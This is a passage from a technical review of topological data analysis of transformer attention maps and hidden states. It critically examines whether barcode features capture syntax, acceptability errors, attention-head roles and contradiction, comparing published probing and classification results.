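Beating a model's probability score is therefore weak evidence that a topological method has found something special in the attention maps, because asking the model a simple question can also beat that score.

Tang and Qu asked newer models to choose the better sentence of each original pair. GPT-6 Luna matched the human majority on 93.7% of the 348 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 94.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 95.3%, all slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But on the few pairs where people didn't support BLiMP's label, the models departed from it only 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a single human judge.

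## Do the features follow the syntactic structure of a sentence?

Predicting whether a sentence is acceptable is different from knowing its grammatical structure. Linguists often describe that structure as a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "These casseroles disgust Kayla", "these" depends on "casseroles", while "casseroles" and "Kayla" both depend on the verb, as its subject and object. Changing "disgust" to "disgusts" makes the sentence unacceptable but doesn't change these links. To tell the two sentences apart, a feature must therefore record something other than the parse, and it needn't record the parse at all.

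High scores on CoLA or BLiMP therefore don't show that topological features reflect the parse. More relevant evidence comes from attempts to read syntactic properties from the features and from comparisons of spanning trees with parses.

### What the 2021 features encode

Kushnareva and colleagues ran the earliest test of this kind as part of their study of machine-written text. Their detection scores are now mostly of historical interest, because the text came from GPT-2 and GROVER, both from 2019. On texts from GPT-2 Small, a classifier using their full feature set scored almost 20 percentage points higher than one using counts of words and word pairs. When they trained detectors on GPT-2 Small and tested them on its larger versions, the detectors that used counts of edges, components and cycles lost the least accuracy.

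One result bears on syntax. The total length of the H0 bars was enough on its own to detect GPT-2 Small's texts with 82% accuracy. For one head and a text of n tokens, this total is

sum of H0 bars = (n − 1) − M

where M is the total attention weight on the edges of the spanning tree. Human texts tended to have a lower sum, and so more weight on the tree. Length probably explains little of this, since the researchers cut the texts to 128 tokens. Kushnareva and colleagues concluded that BERT focuses more on sentence structure when it reads human text. That would follow only if the tree's edges were grammatical links, and they didn't compare the trees with parses.

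SentEval, a set of probing tasks with 25,000 training and 5,000 test sentences each, was used to test what the features encode. One task is to sort sentences into six classes by length, and another is to sort them into seven classes by the depth of their syntax tree (its number of levels). The classes were equally common, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time for length and 14% for depth. For every head of a frozen BERT, one logistic regression classifier was trained on the head's output and another on the topological features of its attention map.

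| Property | Layers where head outputs encode it best | Layers where topological features encode it best |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 1 to 8 | 1, and a few heads in 2, 4, 5 and 9 to 11 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 |

The study shows each head's accuracy in heat maps, which make it easier to compare layers than to judge effect sizes. Accuracy often dropped considerably when the classifier used topological features instead of the head's output, and it dropped most on tasks about meaning. Kushnareva and colleagues conclude that the features capture surface and syntactic properties but not semantic ones.

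The depth result is the best sign in this study that barcodes carry syntactic information. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, but the barcodes encode length best in layer 1 and depth best in layers 5 to 9, which is some evidence that the classifier wasn't just measuring length again. Other methods find syntax in overlapping layers. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports that syntactic heads are mostly in layers 4 to 8.

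Even so, depth is a very small part of a parse. Ten words can form 100 million trees if you count only which words are linked. Knowing the depth rules out some of these but leaves a huge number.

### Spanning trees and parse trees

The H0 bars come from a tree on the sentence's tokens, and a dependency parse is a tree on its words, so the two can be compared. In "John sang beautifully", two of the token tree's four edges, John–sang and sang–beautifully, are grammatical relations. The other two involve [CLS]. Any tree that includes both [CLS] and [SEP] must have at least two edges that touch a special token, and none of these can be in the parse. In heads that attend mostly to [SEP], the tree can be a star with no edges between words.

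Without the special tokens, the example's spanning tree would match the parse perfectly. But a chain that links each word to the next would also match it, and building that chain requires no knowledge of grammar. Many English words depend on a neighbour, so any claim that attention trees resemble parses has to show that they match parses better than this chain does.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran this comparison on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each. They removed the special tokens, combined the pieces of split words, and, for each head, computed the spanning tree with the highest total attention. Unlike the tree behind H0, theirs used the direction of attention. They measured the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the parse's links that also appear in the predicted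 tree, ignoring their direction and type.

The best trees usually scored higher than the chain, but not by much. The method also gave them an advantage by starting each tree from the correct root of the parse, which the chain didn't use. Htut and colleagues concluded that no single head parses whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Kushnareva and colleagues cite the same experiment as achieving a "prominent" score and as evidence that attention graphs capture grammatical links, which overstates the result for whole trees.

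Htut and colleagues got better results for individual relations. They linked each word to the one it attends to most and reported the best head for each relation. The table gives the percentage of links found. The positional guess always uses the most common distance for each relation, such as one word to the right for an adjective.

| Relation | Example of a linked pair | BERT | BERT fine-tuned on CoLA | Positional guess | BERT with random weights |
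|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | John–sang | 60.7 | 59.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Object | eat–apples | 86.4 | 84.2 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner | the–dog | 96.3 | 96.2 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Adjective | red–car | 84.0 | 86.4 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | sang–beautifully | 62.6 | 63.8 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Adverbial clause | left–rained, in "She left because it rained" | 26.6 | 28.0 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

Some heads clearly follow objects and determiners, while the gains for adjectives and adverbs are small. The figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of 384 heads on the same sentences they used for scoring. But the random model's heads were picked the same way and still did badly, so selection can't explain most of the difference. The later review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) lists several studies that also found heads for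 particular syntactic relations.

The CoLA column shows that fine-tuning on acceptability labels hardly changed how well the heads matched the parse. Yet the same kind of fine-tuning clearly raised the scores that Cherniavskii and colleagues got from topological features, both in-domain and out-of-domain. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sizes of BERT, but it suggests that the features got better at predicting acceptability without the attention maps getting closer to the parse.

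A head's spanning tree need not match the parse. The method assumes that every grammatically linked pair of words gets more attention than every unlinked pair, as *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) spells out. Attention can also be strong between words that refer to the same thing or have similar meanings, and a single such link can displace a grammatical one. The method also assumes that one head holds the whole tree, but according to the 2020 survey, information about one type of relation is often split across many heads, and sometimes many heads do the same job.

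A more natural approach is to combine the heads. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) does this for decoder models by finding the best head for each relation and then scoring all the relations together. Clark and colleagues' trained probe also combined the heads. Both methods use parsed sentences to decide which heads matter for what. H0 features are computed without parsed sentences, and each head gets its own barcode from its strongest links.

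### Recovering the parse from hidden states

The best-known evidence that BERT encodes parse trees comes from hidden states, not attention maps. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, started from the number of steps between two words in the parse tree. In "John sang beautifully", "John" is one step from "sang" and two from "beautifully". Words that are next to each other in a sentence can be further apart in the tree than words that are not. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is next to "was", but "chef" is closer to "was" in the tree because it was the chef who was out of food.

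The structural probe looks for a way to make distances between hidden states match these numbers of steps. It multiplies each hidden state h by one matrix B, the same for all sentences, and uses the squared distance

d(i, j) = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²

Training adjusts B to reduce the gap between d(i, j) and the true number of steps for all pairs of words in a collection of parsed sentences. The language model stays frozen. To parse a new sentence, the method computes the distances and takes the minimum spanning tree.

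Hidden states encode much besides syntax, and the matrix B can discard what is irrelevant. Hewitt and Manning found no further gain when the projected vectors had more than 64 or 128 numbers, compared with 1,024 in BERT-large's hidden states. The table gives their scores on newspaper sentences. ELMo is a 2018 language model built from LSTMs.

| Source of the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8 |
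| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained LSTM | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

BERT-large beat the chain by 33.6 points. The untrained LSTM is an important control because it has the same capacity as ELMo to mix information between words but has learned nothing from text. Its score of 59.8 is therefore what the probe can achieve through its own training, and most of its gains over the chain were simple departures from word order. BERT-large's 22.7-point lead over the untrained LSTM is better evidence of what BERT learned than its lead over the chain.

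The structural probe learned from parsed sentences, while the spanning trees of Htut and colleagues involved no training, so comparing their results doesn't show that only hidden states contain syntax. The 77% accuracy of Clark and colleagues' probe suggests that attention maps also hold much of the parse if a classifier can learn how to combine them. But attention maps leave out a good part of the computation. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off parts of a model as it carried out syntactic transformations. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately, accounted for 65% of the total effect, and attention for 35%.

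### What the structural probe misses

More recent studies have found that the structural probe depends heavily on word distance. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested it on BERT-large and two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one property at a time. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", for example, the adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered the accuracy on this link by about 0.4. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet".

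The probe still did far better than a tree built from the raw hidden states without a learned matrix. This matters for topology because a barcode of raw hidden states uses the same unadjusted distances. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) also builds trees without a learned matrix, by linking each token to the most similar earlier token. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, connected pieces of these trees covered runs of adjacent tokens most often in the middle layers, and less often when the researchers shuffled the text. The trees therefore depend on word order, but *StructLens* doesn't measure whether they agree with parses.

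Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately in five models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probe did best on fixed combinations, such as multiword expressions, and worst on links between clauses. A relation's frequency didn't explain the differences. Three other properties accounted for about 74% of the variation in BERT: the typical distance between the two words, how much that distance varies, and the diversity of the words that others depend on. The effect of this diversity suggests that the model's encoding of a relation isn't fully abstract, since an abstract rule for objects should work equally well for any verb. The results were similar for the other models, and GPT-2 reached a UUAS of about 0.78.

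The probe may also respond to structure that dependency parses leave out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses questions in which certain words are always the same number of steps apart in the dependency parse. Yet the probe's distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause was smaller than in the baseline for clauses with a finite verb and larger for those with an infinitive. Linguists have more than one theory of syntactic structure, so a mismatch with one style of parse isn't always a failure to represent syntax.

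As with other probes, none of this shows that a model uses the trees, and Vigneaux and colleagues say so of their own results.

### How a barcode can respond to syntax without containing the parse

The structural probe and the H0 barcode both use a minimum spanning tree, but the barcode keeps less information. The probe keeps the distance between every pair of named words. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that these distances determine the undirected parse exactly, because linked words are those one step apart. The barcode in the worked example keeps four lengths but not which tokens they join. Five tokens can form 125 different trees, and the four lengths can be assigned to each tree's edges in 24 ways, so 3,000 weighted trees have the same H0 bars. Attention weights could produce any of them.

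The loss would be even clearer if a head's distances were exactly the numbers of steps between words in the parse tree. Every tree on n words has n − 1 links of length 1, so every sentence of n words would have the same n − 1 bars, all of length 1. The H0 features would contain no syntactic information, even though the distances contained the whole parse.

Loop bars would help only a little. Distances along a tree never produce a loop bar if the filtration fills in triangles. In the graph-only version, each pair of words that aren't directly linked starts a loop bar at the distance between them. For four words in a chain, these bars start at 2, 2 and 3, while for a star they start at 2, 2 and 2. The barcode can distinguish some tree shapes, but it can't identify the word at the centre of the star. Distinguishing shapes would still give some information about a tree's depth, which also doesn't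 depend on which word is where.

Links in real attention maps, unlike those in this imaginary case, vary in strength, so H0 features may reflect grammar. Suppose a head links verbs to their subjects, and the link weakens when the verb has the wrong ending. For "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", the edge between "casseroles" and "disgusts" would get longer and the average bar length would rise, as long as no other route connected the two words more strongly. The feature would respond to the agreement error even though the parse hadn't changed and the barcode doesn't identify subjects or verbs.

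There is some evidence that errors disturb a model's internal links in this way, though it comes from hidden states rather than attention maps. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probes made more mistakes about which noun belongs to a verb when the verb had the wrong form. Stanford NLP shows an example in which the wrong form made little difference, but it is only one sentence, while Diego-Simón and colleagues used a large controlled set.

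Sentences with different subjects and objects can also have the same barcode. If a head links the nouns to the verb equally strongly in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", their barcodes will be the same and won't show who chased whom.

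## Which attention heads and which kinds of error carry the signal?

The three studies that trained acceptability classifiers each examined which errors the classifier catches, which of BERT's 144 heads it relies on, or both. Most of their analyses use fine-tuned models, so the results partly reflect how training on acceptability labels changed the attention maps.

### Results by type of sentence

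Cherniavskii and colleagues used a version of CoLA's development set annotated with the constructions each sentence contains, such as a question or an embedded clause. They computed a separate MCC for each construction, using fine-tuned English BERT and XLM-R.

The classifiers did well on simple clauses and on sentences with marked argument structure (an unusual arrangement of a verb's subject, objects and prepositional phrases). Scores were only moderate for questions, for adjuncts (optional phrases such as "in the morning"), and for a group that includes negative polarity items and comparatives. The full feature set sometimes beat the fine-tuned model, while H0M alone roughly matched it.

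These annotations record what a sentence contains, not what is wrong with it, so the error in an unacceptable question may be unrelated to its being a question. That may be why argument structure looks easy here but was among the weakest phenomena on BLiMP, where each pair isolates one error and the models were frozen.

Cherniavskii and colleagues conclude that topology captures agreement and sentence structure well but may miss word choice, optional elements and abstract aspects of meaning. The weak results on Swedish word errors also suggest such gaps. But a low score for one construction could also mean that it is hard for any classifier, so the gaps are a reasonable guess more than a finding.

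### Results by type of error

Proskurina and colleagues grouped the unacceptable sentences by type of error. Their table gives each group's recall, the percentage of its sentences that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the in-domain and out-of-domain development sets.

| Group | Russian BERT | With topological features | English BERT | With topological features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
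| Acceptable sentences | 92.1 | 80.6 | 94.3 | 84.5 |
| Morphology | 20.0 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 82.5 |
| Syntax | 55.7 | 76.6 | 55.6 | 73.0 |
| Semantics | 25.0 | 46.6 | 63.0 | 76.3 |
| Hallucination | 53.9 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 78.8 |

Morphological errors are wrong word forms. For Russian, "hallucination" refers to errors in machine-produced sentences, most of which are well formed but don't make sense. For English, it means a missing or extra word.

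The features raised recall on every type of error in both languages, but recall on acceptable sentences fell by about 10 points or more. Part of the gain may therefore come from labeling more sentences unacceptable. A classifier that rejected every sentence would have 100% recall on all four error types and 0% on acceptable sentences.

The MCC, which reflects both kinds of mistake, suggests that much of the Russian gain in catching errors came from rejecting more sentences, including acceptable ones. On the out-of-domain sentences, recall on hallucinations rose by 20 points and recall on acceptable sentences fell from 90.3 to 75.0, while the MCC barely changed. The in-domain MCC rose, but accuracy slipped from 80.3% to 80.1%. A fairer test would lower BERT's threshold for rejecting a sentence until it also accepted only 80.6% of the acceptable ones, and then compare recall on errors.

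The gain in morphology, the largest in the table, also rests on few sentences. In-domain recall rose from 12.5% to 56.2%, which is consistent with BERT catching 2 of 16 sentences and the topological classifier catching 9. The out-of-domain figures are consistent with BERT catching 17 of 64 and the topological classifier 33.

The gains mostly disappear with the larger Russian RoBERTa. In-domain recall on morphology fell from 50.0% to 31.2%, or from 8 to 5 sentences if the group has 16. Out of domain, recall fell slightly in every group, including the acceptable sentences. Yet Proskurina and colleagues report that the features raised this model's accuracy on the same out-of-domain sentences from 79.3% to 80.1%. Accuracy can't rise if recall falls in every group, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs or contain a mistake.

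The Russian and English results don't clearly confirm that the features miss errors of meaning, as the Swedish results suggested. In Russian, semantic errors have the lowest recall of the four error types even with the features, but BERT alone also did badly on them. In English, semantic errors were slightly easier to detect than syntactic ones, though the out-of-domain data seems to include only 13 sentences with semantic errors.

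Proskurina and colleagues read the out-of-domain Russian sentences that BERT wrongly accepted and the topological classifier rejected. The errors covered at most three tokens and often involved words that don't exist, such as "ekhaj" for the imperative of "go". Others were local changes of word order or nonsense like "They read my complaints onto themselves." Both classifiers tended to miss errors in long sentences, including agreement errors between distant words.

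It's a little surprising that invented words are prominent here, given the failure on Swedish word formation. One possible explanation is that an invented word splits into extra tokens, which changes the attention map even if the model doesn't detect the error. A wrong but existing word, like the Swedish "busiga", doesn't necessarily have this effect.

Proskurina and colleagues found that distances to fixed attention patterns, which are not topological features, were useful for word-level errors in spelling, punctuation and agreement. Graph counts and barcode statistics contributed about equally to judging more complicated grammatical errors.

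### Which layers and heads matter

The frozen models provide the clearest evidence on heads. For each BLiMP phenomenon, Cherniavskii and colleagues looked for the head whose average bar length best distinguished the acceptable sentence from the unacceptable one. Counting layers from 0 to 11, BERT's best heads were in layers 3, 6 to 9 and 11, and RoBERTa's were in layers 3, 8, 9 and 11.

The same head is often the best one for several grammatical phenomena. In BERT, head 0 of layer 8 was the best for argument structure, control and raising, and subject-verb agreement. Head 0 of layer 7 was the best for binding and determiner-noun agreement. But a head that is best for some phenomena can be much weaker on others. On binding, the layer 8 head got 63.4% of pairs right, compared with 80.4% for the layer 7 head.

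This head may serve several grammatical functions, as Cherniavskii and colleagues describe it, or it may respond to something that many errors share, such as an unexpected word. Average bar length can't distinguish between these explanations.

In fine-tuned models, the signal comes from higher layers. Proskurina and colleagues traced their classifier's weights back to individual heads and found that the most useful features came from the last layer for English and from layer 6 upwards for Russian. Heads in the middle layers contributed more to detecting syntactic and morphological errors in both languages. The heads that contributed most to wrong predictions were nearly all different from those that contributed most to right ones.

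Perez and Reinauer ranked heads by how sensitive their classifier's output was to small changes in each head's persistence images, averaged over many sentences. The highest-ranked heads were again mostly in the deep layers. The ranking hardly depended on the symmetrising rule or the number of sentences.

### How few heads are enough?

Perez and Reinauer then retrained the classifier on images from only the top-ranked heads and, separately, on images from all the other heads. The table gives the MCC on CoLA for BERT fine-tuned for 4 epochs. The classifier scored 0.539 with all 144 heads, and BERT itself scored 0.518.

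| Number of top heads | Using only these heads | Using all the other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.533 |
| 30 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.557 | 0.486 |
| 70 | 0.557 | 0 |

The classifier did as well with ten heads as with 144, and in this setup it did as well with only two. But it also did nearly as well without the ten best heads as with them. The signal is therefore redundant, and a high rank doesn't mean that a head has information the others lack. With this much redundancy, ten randomly chosen heads might also do well, so it would be useful to test them.

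The zero in the last row looks like a failure of training rather than a lack of information. The accuracy in that run was 30.9%, which is what a classifier gets by rejecting every sentence. When Perez and Reinauer removed the same 70 heads but used the minimum rule, the score was 0.540, and with BERT fine-tuned for 10 epochs it was 0.562. Two other settings collapsed in the same way.

Perez and Reinauer's pruning reduced the number of attention maps given to the classifier to ten but left all of BERT's heads in place. The whole model still ran, so those ten maps depended on everything the earlier layers had computed. The result concerns how many maps the classifier needs as input and doesn't show how many heads BERT needs to classify a sentence.

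The useful heads also differ between tasks. On film reviews, a classifier using the ten best heads for CoLA reached an MCC of 0.413, while one using ten heads chosen for the reviews reached 0.779. The second classifier's settings were also tuned on the reviews, but that tuning changed the MCC by only 0.011 when all 144 heads were used.

Cherniavskii and colleagues found similar redundancy with a simpler method. They ranked heads by how well any of their features correlated with the training labels, and fewer than 40 heads were enough for a satisfactory score. A plausible reason is that heads in the same layer often distribute their attention in similar ways, as Clark and colleagues found in pretrained BERT. They suggest that BERT's training may encourage this duplication by randomly setting some attention weights to zero.

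### Attention to [SEP] or to the main verb?

Perez and Reinauer plotted the attention maps of their three best heads for ten acceptable and ten unacceptable sentences and found that nearly all the attention went to [SEP]. In such a map, the spanning tree is a star with [SEP] at its centre. Each H0 bar then corresponds to one token, and the bar is shorter when that token is more strongly linked to [SEP].

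Attention to [SEP] is an odd place to find information about grammar, since Clark and colleagues had argued that it is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. A head has to put its attention somewhere even when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also found that from layer 5 upwards, changing the attention to [SEP] would barely change BERT's predictions of hidden words.

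Proskurina and colleagues report a different pattern, in which most of the attention in acceptable sentences tends to go to a single token, usually the main verb, while the weights in unacceptable sentences are more even.

The two findings are more consistent than they seem. Part of the evidence for the second is that acceptability in Russian BERT correlates positively with the average number of links per token at a threshold of 0.5. Each row of the attention map sums to 1, so a token can give more than half its attention to only one token. The feature therefore measures roughly how many tokens concentrate their attention on a single token, but not which token that is. A sentence in which every word attends mostly to [SEP] would score as high as one in which every word attends mostly to the verb.

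Perez and Reinauer's classifier seems to have picked up something similar. For acceptable sentences, bars that ended at distances of about 0.7 to 0.8 pushed its output towards "unacceptable". A token with such a bar joins the rest of the text only through a weight of 0.2 to 0.3, so its attention is probably spread out. (For unacceptable sentences, a bar of any length pushed the output the same way, so this isn't a simple rule about length.)

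Both studies therefore link concentrated attention with acceptability, and they differ mainly on which token receives it. Other evidence favours [SEP]. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for heads in which many tokens attend to the same verb, noun, subject, object or negation word. They found this pattern almost only for [CLS] and [SEP], with [CLS] more common in early layers and [SEP] in later ones. However, they didn't test models fine-tuned on CoLA, and the verb could still be the main target in a few heads. Rebuilding the attention graphs without the special tokens would show directly how much of the signal depends on them.

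Attention to [SEP] could reveal whether a sentence is acceptable even if BERT makes no use of the token. The simplest explanation is that a topological classifier takes the attention weights themselves as input. When a head's function applies to a token, that token puts less attention on [SEP]. If an error changes which tokens the function applies to, the weights on [SEP] change too, and the classifier can use that change.

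Measurements of what [SEP] contributes support this explanation. A large weight has little effect on a head's output if the value vector it multiplies is tiny. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) accounted for the size of these vectors and found that [SEP] contributes little despite its large weights. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removed the part of the attention map that cancels out when the head combines it with the value vectors. In the part that remained, the weights on [SEP] and punctuation were different, and linguistic features received more weight.

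*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) offers a rival explanation, based on tracing how much each input token contributes to later hidden states. It concludes that BERT stores general context in [SEP] and that heads attending to [SEP] draw on this context. If so, these heads would be passing information around, and it would be less surprising that their attention is informative. Clark and colleagues had doubted this idea because [SEP] gives over 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP], which isn't what you'd expect from a token that gathers context.

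Both explanations could be right for different heads. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of sink within the same image models. In early and middle layers, the sinks mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size, which fits a no-op. In deeper layers, they had value vectors of normal size and added much the same update to every token. The two kinds were indistinguishable from the attention maps alone. Language models may differ, but the same check on Perez and Reinauer's best heads would show which kind of sink they have. Results from newer models are also mixed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with strong sinks had little effect, while *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that heads with equally strong sinks could have opposite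 effects.

Fine-tuning complicates the comparison further. Clark and colleagues studied pretrained BERT on pairs of paragraphs, whereas Perez and Reinauer used a model fine-tuned to judge single sentences. Most of each last-layer attention map can't affect that judgement, because the model computes it from the final hidden state of [CLS], which depends on only one row of each of these maps, the attention from [CLS]. The other rows may still reflect what earlier layers computed, and the barcode includes them too.

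### Clusters of barcodes

Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's attention maps by appearance. Vertical stripes mean that all tokens attend to the same few tokens, and diagonal lines mean that each token attends to its neighbours. Other maps combine the two, show blocks within each of two sentences, or have no fixed pattern. The researchers suggested that the last kind, which they called heterogeneous, was the most likely to reflect linguistic structure. The upper bound on its share of heads ranged from 32% to 61%, depending on the task.

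Perez and Reinauer checked whether heads whose maps belong to the same visual class also have similar barcodes. They measured the distance between each pair of barcodes by matching their bars to give the smallest total difference. They then plotted the 144 heads on a plane, with similar barcodes close together, and coloured each point by the visual class of its map. The colours were spread evenly for H0 bars. For H1 bars, vertical and heterogeneous maps tended to separate, though not into clear groups.

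H0 bars depend only on how strong the links are, not on whether they form a chain, as in a diagonal map, or a star, as in a vertical one. A sharp diagonal map should therefore be closer to a sharp vertical map than to a blurred diagonal one, which makes the mismatch for H0 less surprising.

The barcodes formed clusters, and largely the same heads appeared in them from sentence to sentence. In three example sentences, the H0 clusters had 23, 30 and 59 heads. The second contained 20 of the 23 heads in the first, and the third contained all 23. Random clusters of those sizes would share only about 5 and 9 heads with the first. Perez and Reinauer take this as evidence that heads specialise in particular information, but they couldn't find what the barcodes in the H0 cluster had in common. The same heads could also stay together because of a fixed attention pattern, such as always spreading attention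 widely.

### What fine-tuning changes in each layer

Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention maps before and after fine-tuning and found that the last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks they tested. They left out CoLA, but Proskurina and colleagues later used two measures of change to make a similar comparison for models fine-tuned on CoLA and RuCoLA.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats each row of an attention map as a probability distribution and measures how much the row changes during fine-tuning. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical rows to about 0.69 for rows with no overlap. The other measure is 1 minus the correlation between a topological feature's values before and after fine-tuning, averaged over features and heads.

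The topological features changed most clearly in the last four layers of English BERT, while in Russian BERT the change grew steadily from the bottom layer to the top. The topological distance and the divergence differed most in the first six layers, where changes that were visible in the distance barely appeared in the divergence.

Proskurina and colleagues attribute this to the low thresholds used for the graph counts. Suppose fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.024 to 0.026 and the other weights in the row shrink in proportion. With a threshold of 0.025, the graph gains an edge, which may join two components or close a cycle, but the divergence for that row is only about 0.00002.

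The topological distance is more sensitive to small changes, including some unrelated to grammar, because a weight that happens to lie near a threshold can easily cross it. The topological distance and the divergence also have different scales, so their values in a given layer aren't directly comparable. Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds would show how much the features vary between runs. The topological distance was nearly the same for acceptable sentences and for every type of error, whereas the divergence in the upper layers of Russian BERT was larger for syntactic errors and hallucinations. The lower-layer changes may be real, but no evidence yet links them to particular kinds of error.

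## Can topology detect contradiction and entailment?

*Topological Analysis of Contradictions in Text* (Wu, Niu and Rahman, 2022) and *Topological Data Analysis for Discourse Semantics?* (Savle, Zadrozny and Lee, 2019) are the two main studies of this question. The first built its barcodes from word vectors and the second from weighted word counts, rather than from attention maps. Both tested whether a text's barcode helps a classifier, so neither can show whether a model's attention heads respond to contradiction.

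One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Fun for adults and children" entails "Fun for children". Two texts contradict each other if they can't both be true, and they are neutral if neither relation holds.

### How a sentence becomes a cloud of points

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a single word, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. If you read the numbers as coordinates, each word is a point and a sentence is a cloud of points. Wu and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers, which Uchendu and Le list as Word2Vec. Unlike a hidden state, a word's vector is the same in every sentence.

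The filtration then works as it did for the pentagon, with triangles filled in. "Fun for adults and children" gives five points and four finite component bars, while "Fun for only children" gives four points and three bars.

These clouds lose information that matters for contradiction. They ignore word order, so "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Anna" have identical clouds, and their barcodes are the same as if the second sentence repeated the first. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also tend to have similar vectors, because they occur in similar contexts. Replacing one with the other moves a single point a short way, so by the stability theorem the bars change only a little. Adding "not" adds a point, but its effect on the bars doesn't depend on which word it negates.

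So it isn't obvious why the bars should help. *Does the Geometry of Word Embeddings Help Document Classification?* (2017) found that persistence diagrams, which plot the same births and deaths as a barcode, didn't seem to improve two other tasks, document clustering and sentiment classification.

### Contradictions in MultiNLI

Wu and colleagues used MultiNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. They merged the labels "entailment" and "neutral", which left two labels, contradiction and no contradiction. They trained on five genres and used two test sets, one from the same five genres and one from the other five.

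They appended the 260 longest-lived component bars and the 50 longest-lived loop bars to the sentence representations of three models, just before the final classification step. The models were CBOW, which combines word vectors without regard to order; ESIM, an LSTM-based model designed for inference; and BERT with an extra LSTM layer.

The table gives each score without and with the topological features. Precision (P) is the share of predicted contradictions that are real, and recall (R) is the share of real contradictions that the model detects. The F-score, 2PR / (P + R), is calculated from the published precision and recall.

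| Model and test genres | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW, familiar | 0.753 → 0.753 | 0.718 → 0.733 | 0.404 → 0.389 | 0.517 → 0.508 |
| CBOW, new | 0.761 → 0.762 | 0.752 → 0.764 | 0.414 → 0.403 | 0.534 → 0.528 |
| ESIM, familiar | 0.822 → 0.826 | 0.777 → 0.791 | 0.641 → 0.637 | 0.702 → 0.706 |
| ESIM, new | 0.828 → 0.833 | 0.806 → 0.817 | 0.630 → 0.637 | 0.707 → 0.716 |
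| BERT, familiar | 0.851 → 0.854 | 0.803 → 0.821 | 0.725 → 0.710 | 0.762 → 0.761 |
| BERT, new | 0.859 → 0.859 | 0.820 → 0.838 | 0.733 → 0.711 | 0.774 → 0.769 |

With the features added, BERT labeled fewer pairs as contradictions. On familiar genres, the scores imply about eight fewer false alarms per 1,000 pairs and about five more missed contradictions. Precision rose and recall fell in all ten genres. Wu and colleagues argue that precision matters more because contradictions are rare in real text. That's reasonable, but as with the Russian error types, changing BERT's decision threshold might have the same effect, so it's hard to attribute the gain in precision to the topology. The features' best result was with ESIM on new genres, where precision and recall both rose.

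Most of the 260 component slots must also be empty. For CBOW and ESIM, Wu and colleagues cut each sentence to 25 words. If they computed the bars from the shortened sentences, a pair has at most 50 points and leaves at least 210 slots empty. The number of filled slots would then indicate the length of the text. Uchendu and Le found a similar link in a small test on BERT's attention graphs. Of the pairs of topological and linguistic features they tried, the number of H0 values and text length were the most closely related.

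The empty slots also give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Wu and colleagues tried CBOW with 200, 260 and 300 component slots, with 50 loop slots each time. For nearly all pairs, this should change only the number of empty slots, yet recall on familiar genres ranged from 0.382 to 0.401, a wider gap than BERT's drop from 0.725 to 0.710. They also picked 260 and 50 by comparing test-set scores, but this can't have helped much, because accuracy was almost the same for all six settings they tried.

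### Six types of contradiction

Wu and colleagues sorted 1,000 randomly chosen contradictory pairs into six types. Two people labelled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. "Latent" contradictions have no obvious indicator, such as a negative word or an antonym. The last two columns convert the published scores into rounded numbers of pairs. Those scores are averages from five-fold cross-validation.

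| Type | Example, in paraphrase | Pairs | Found by BERT | Found with topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
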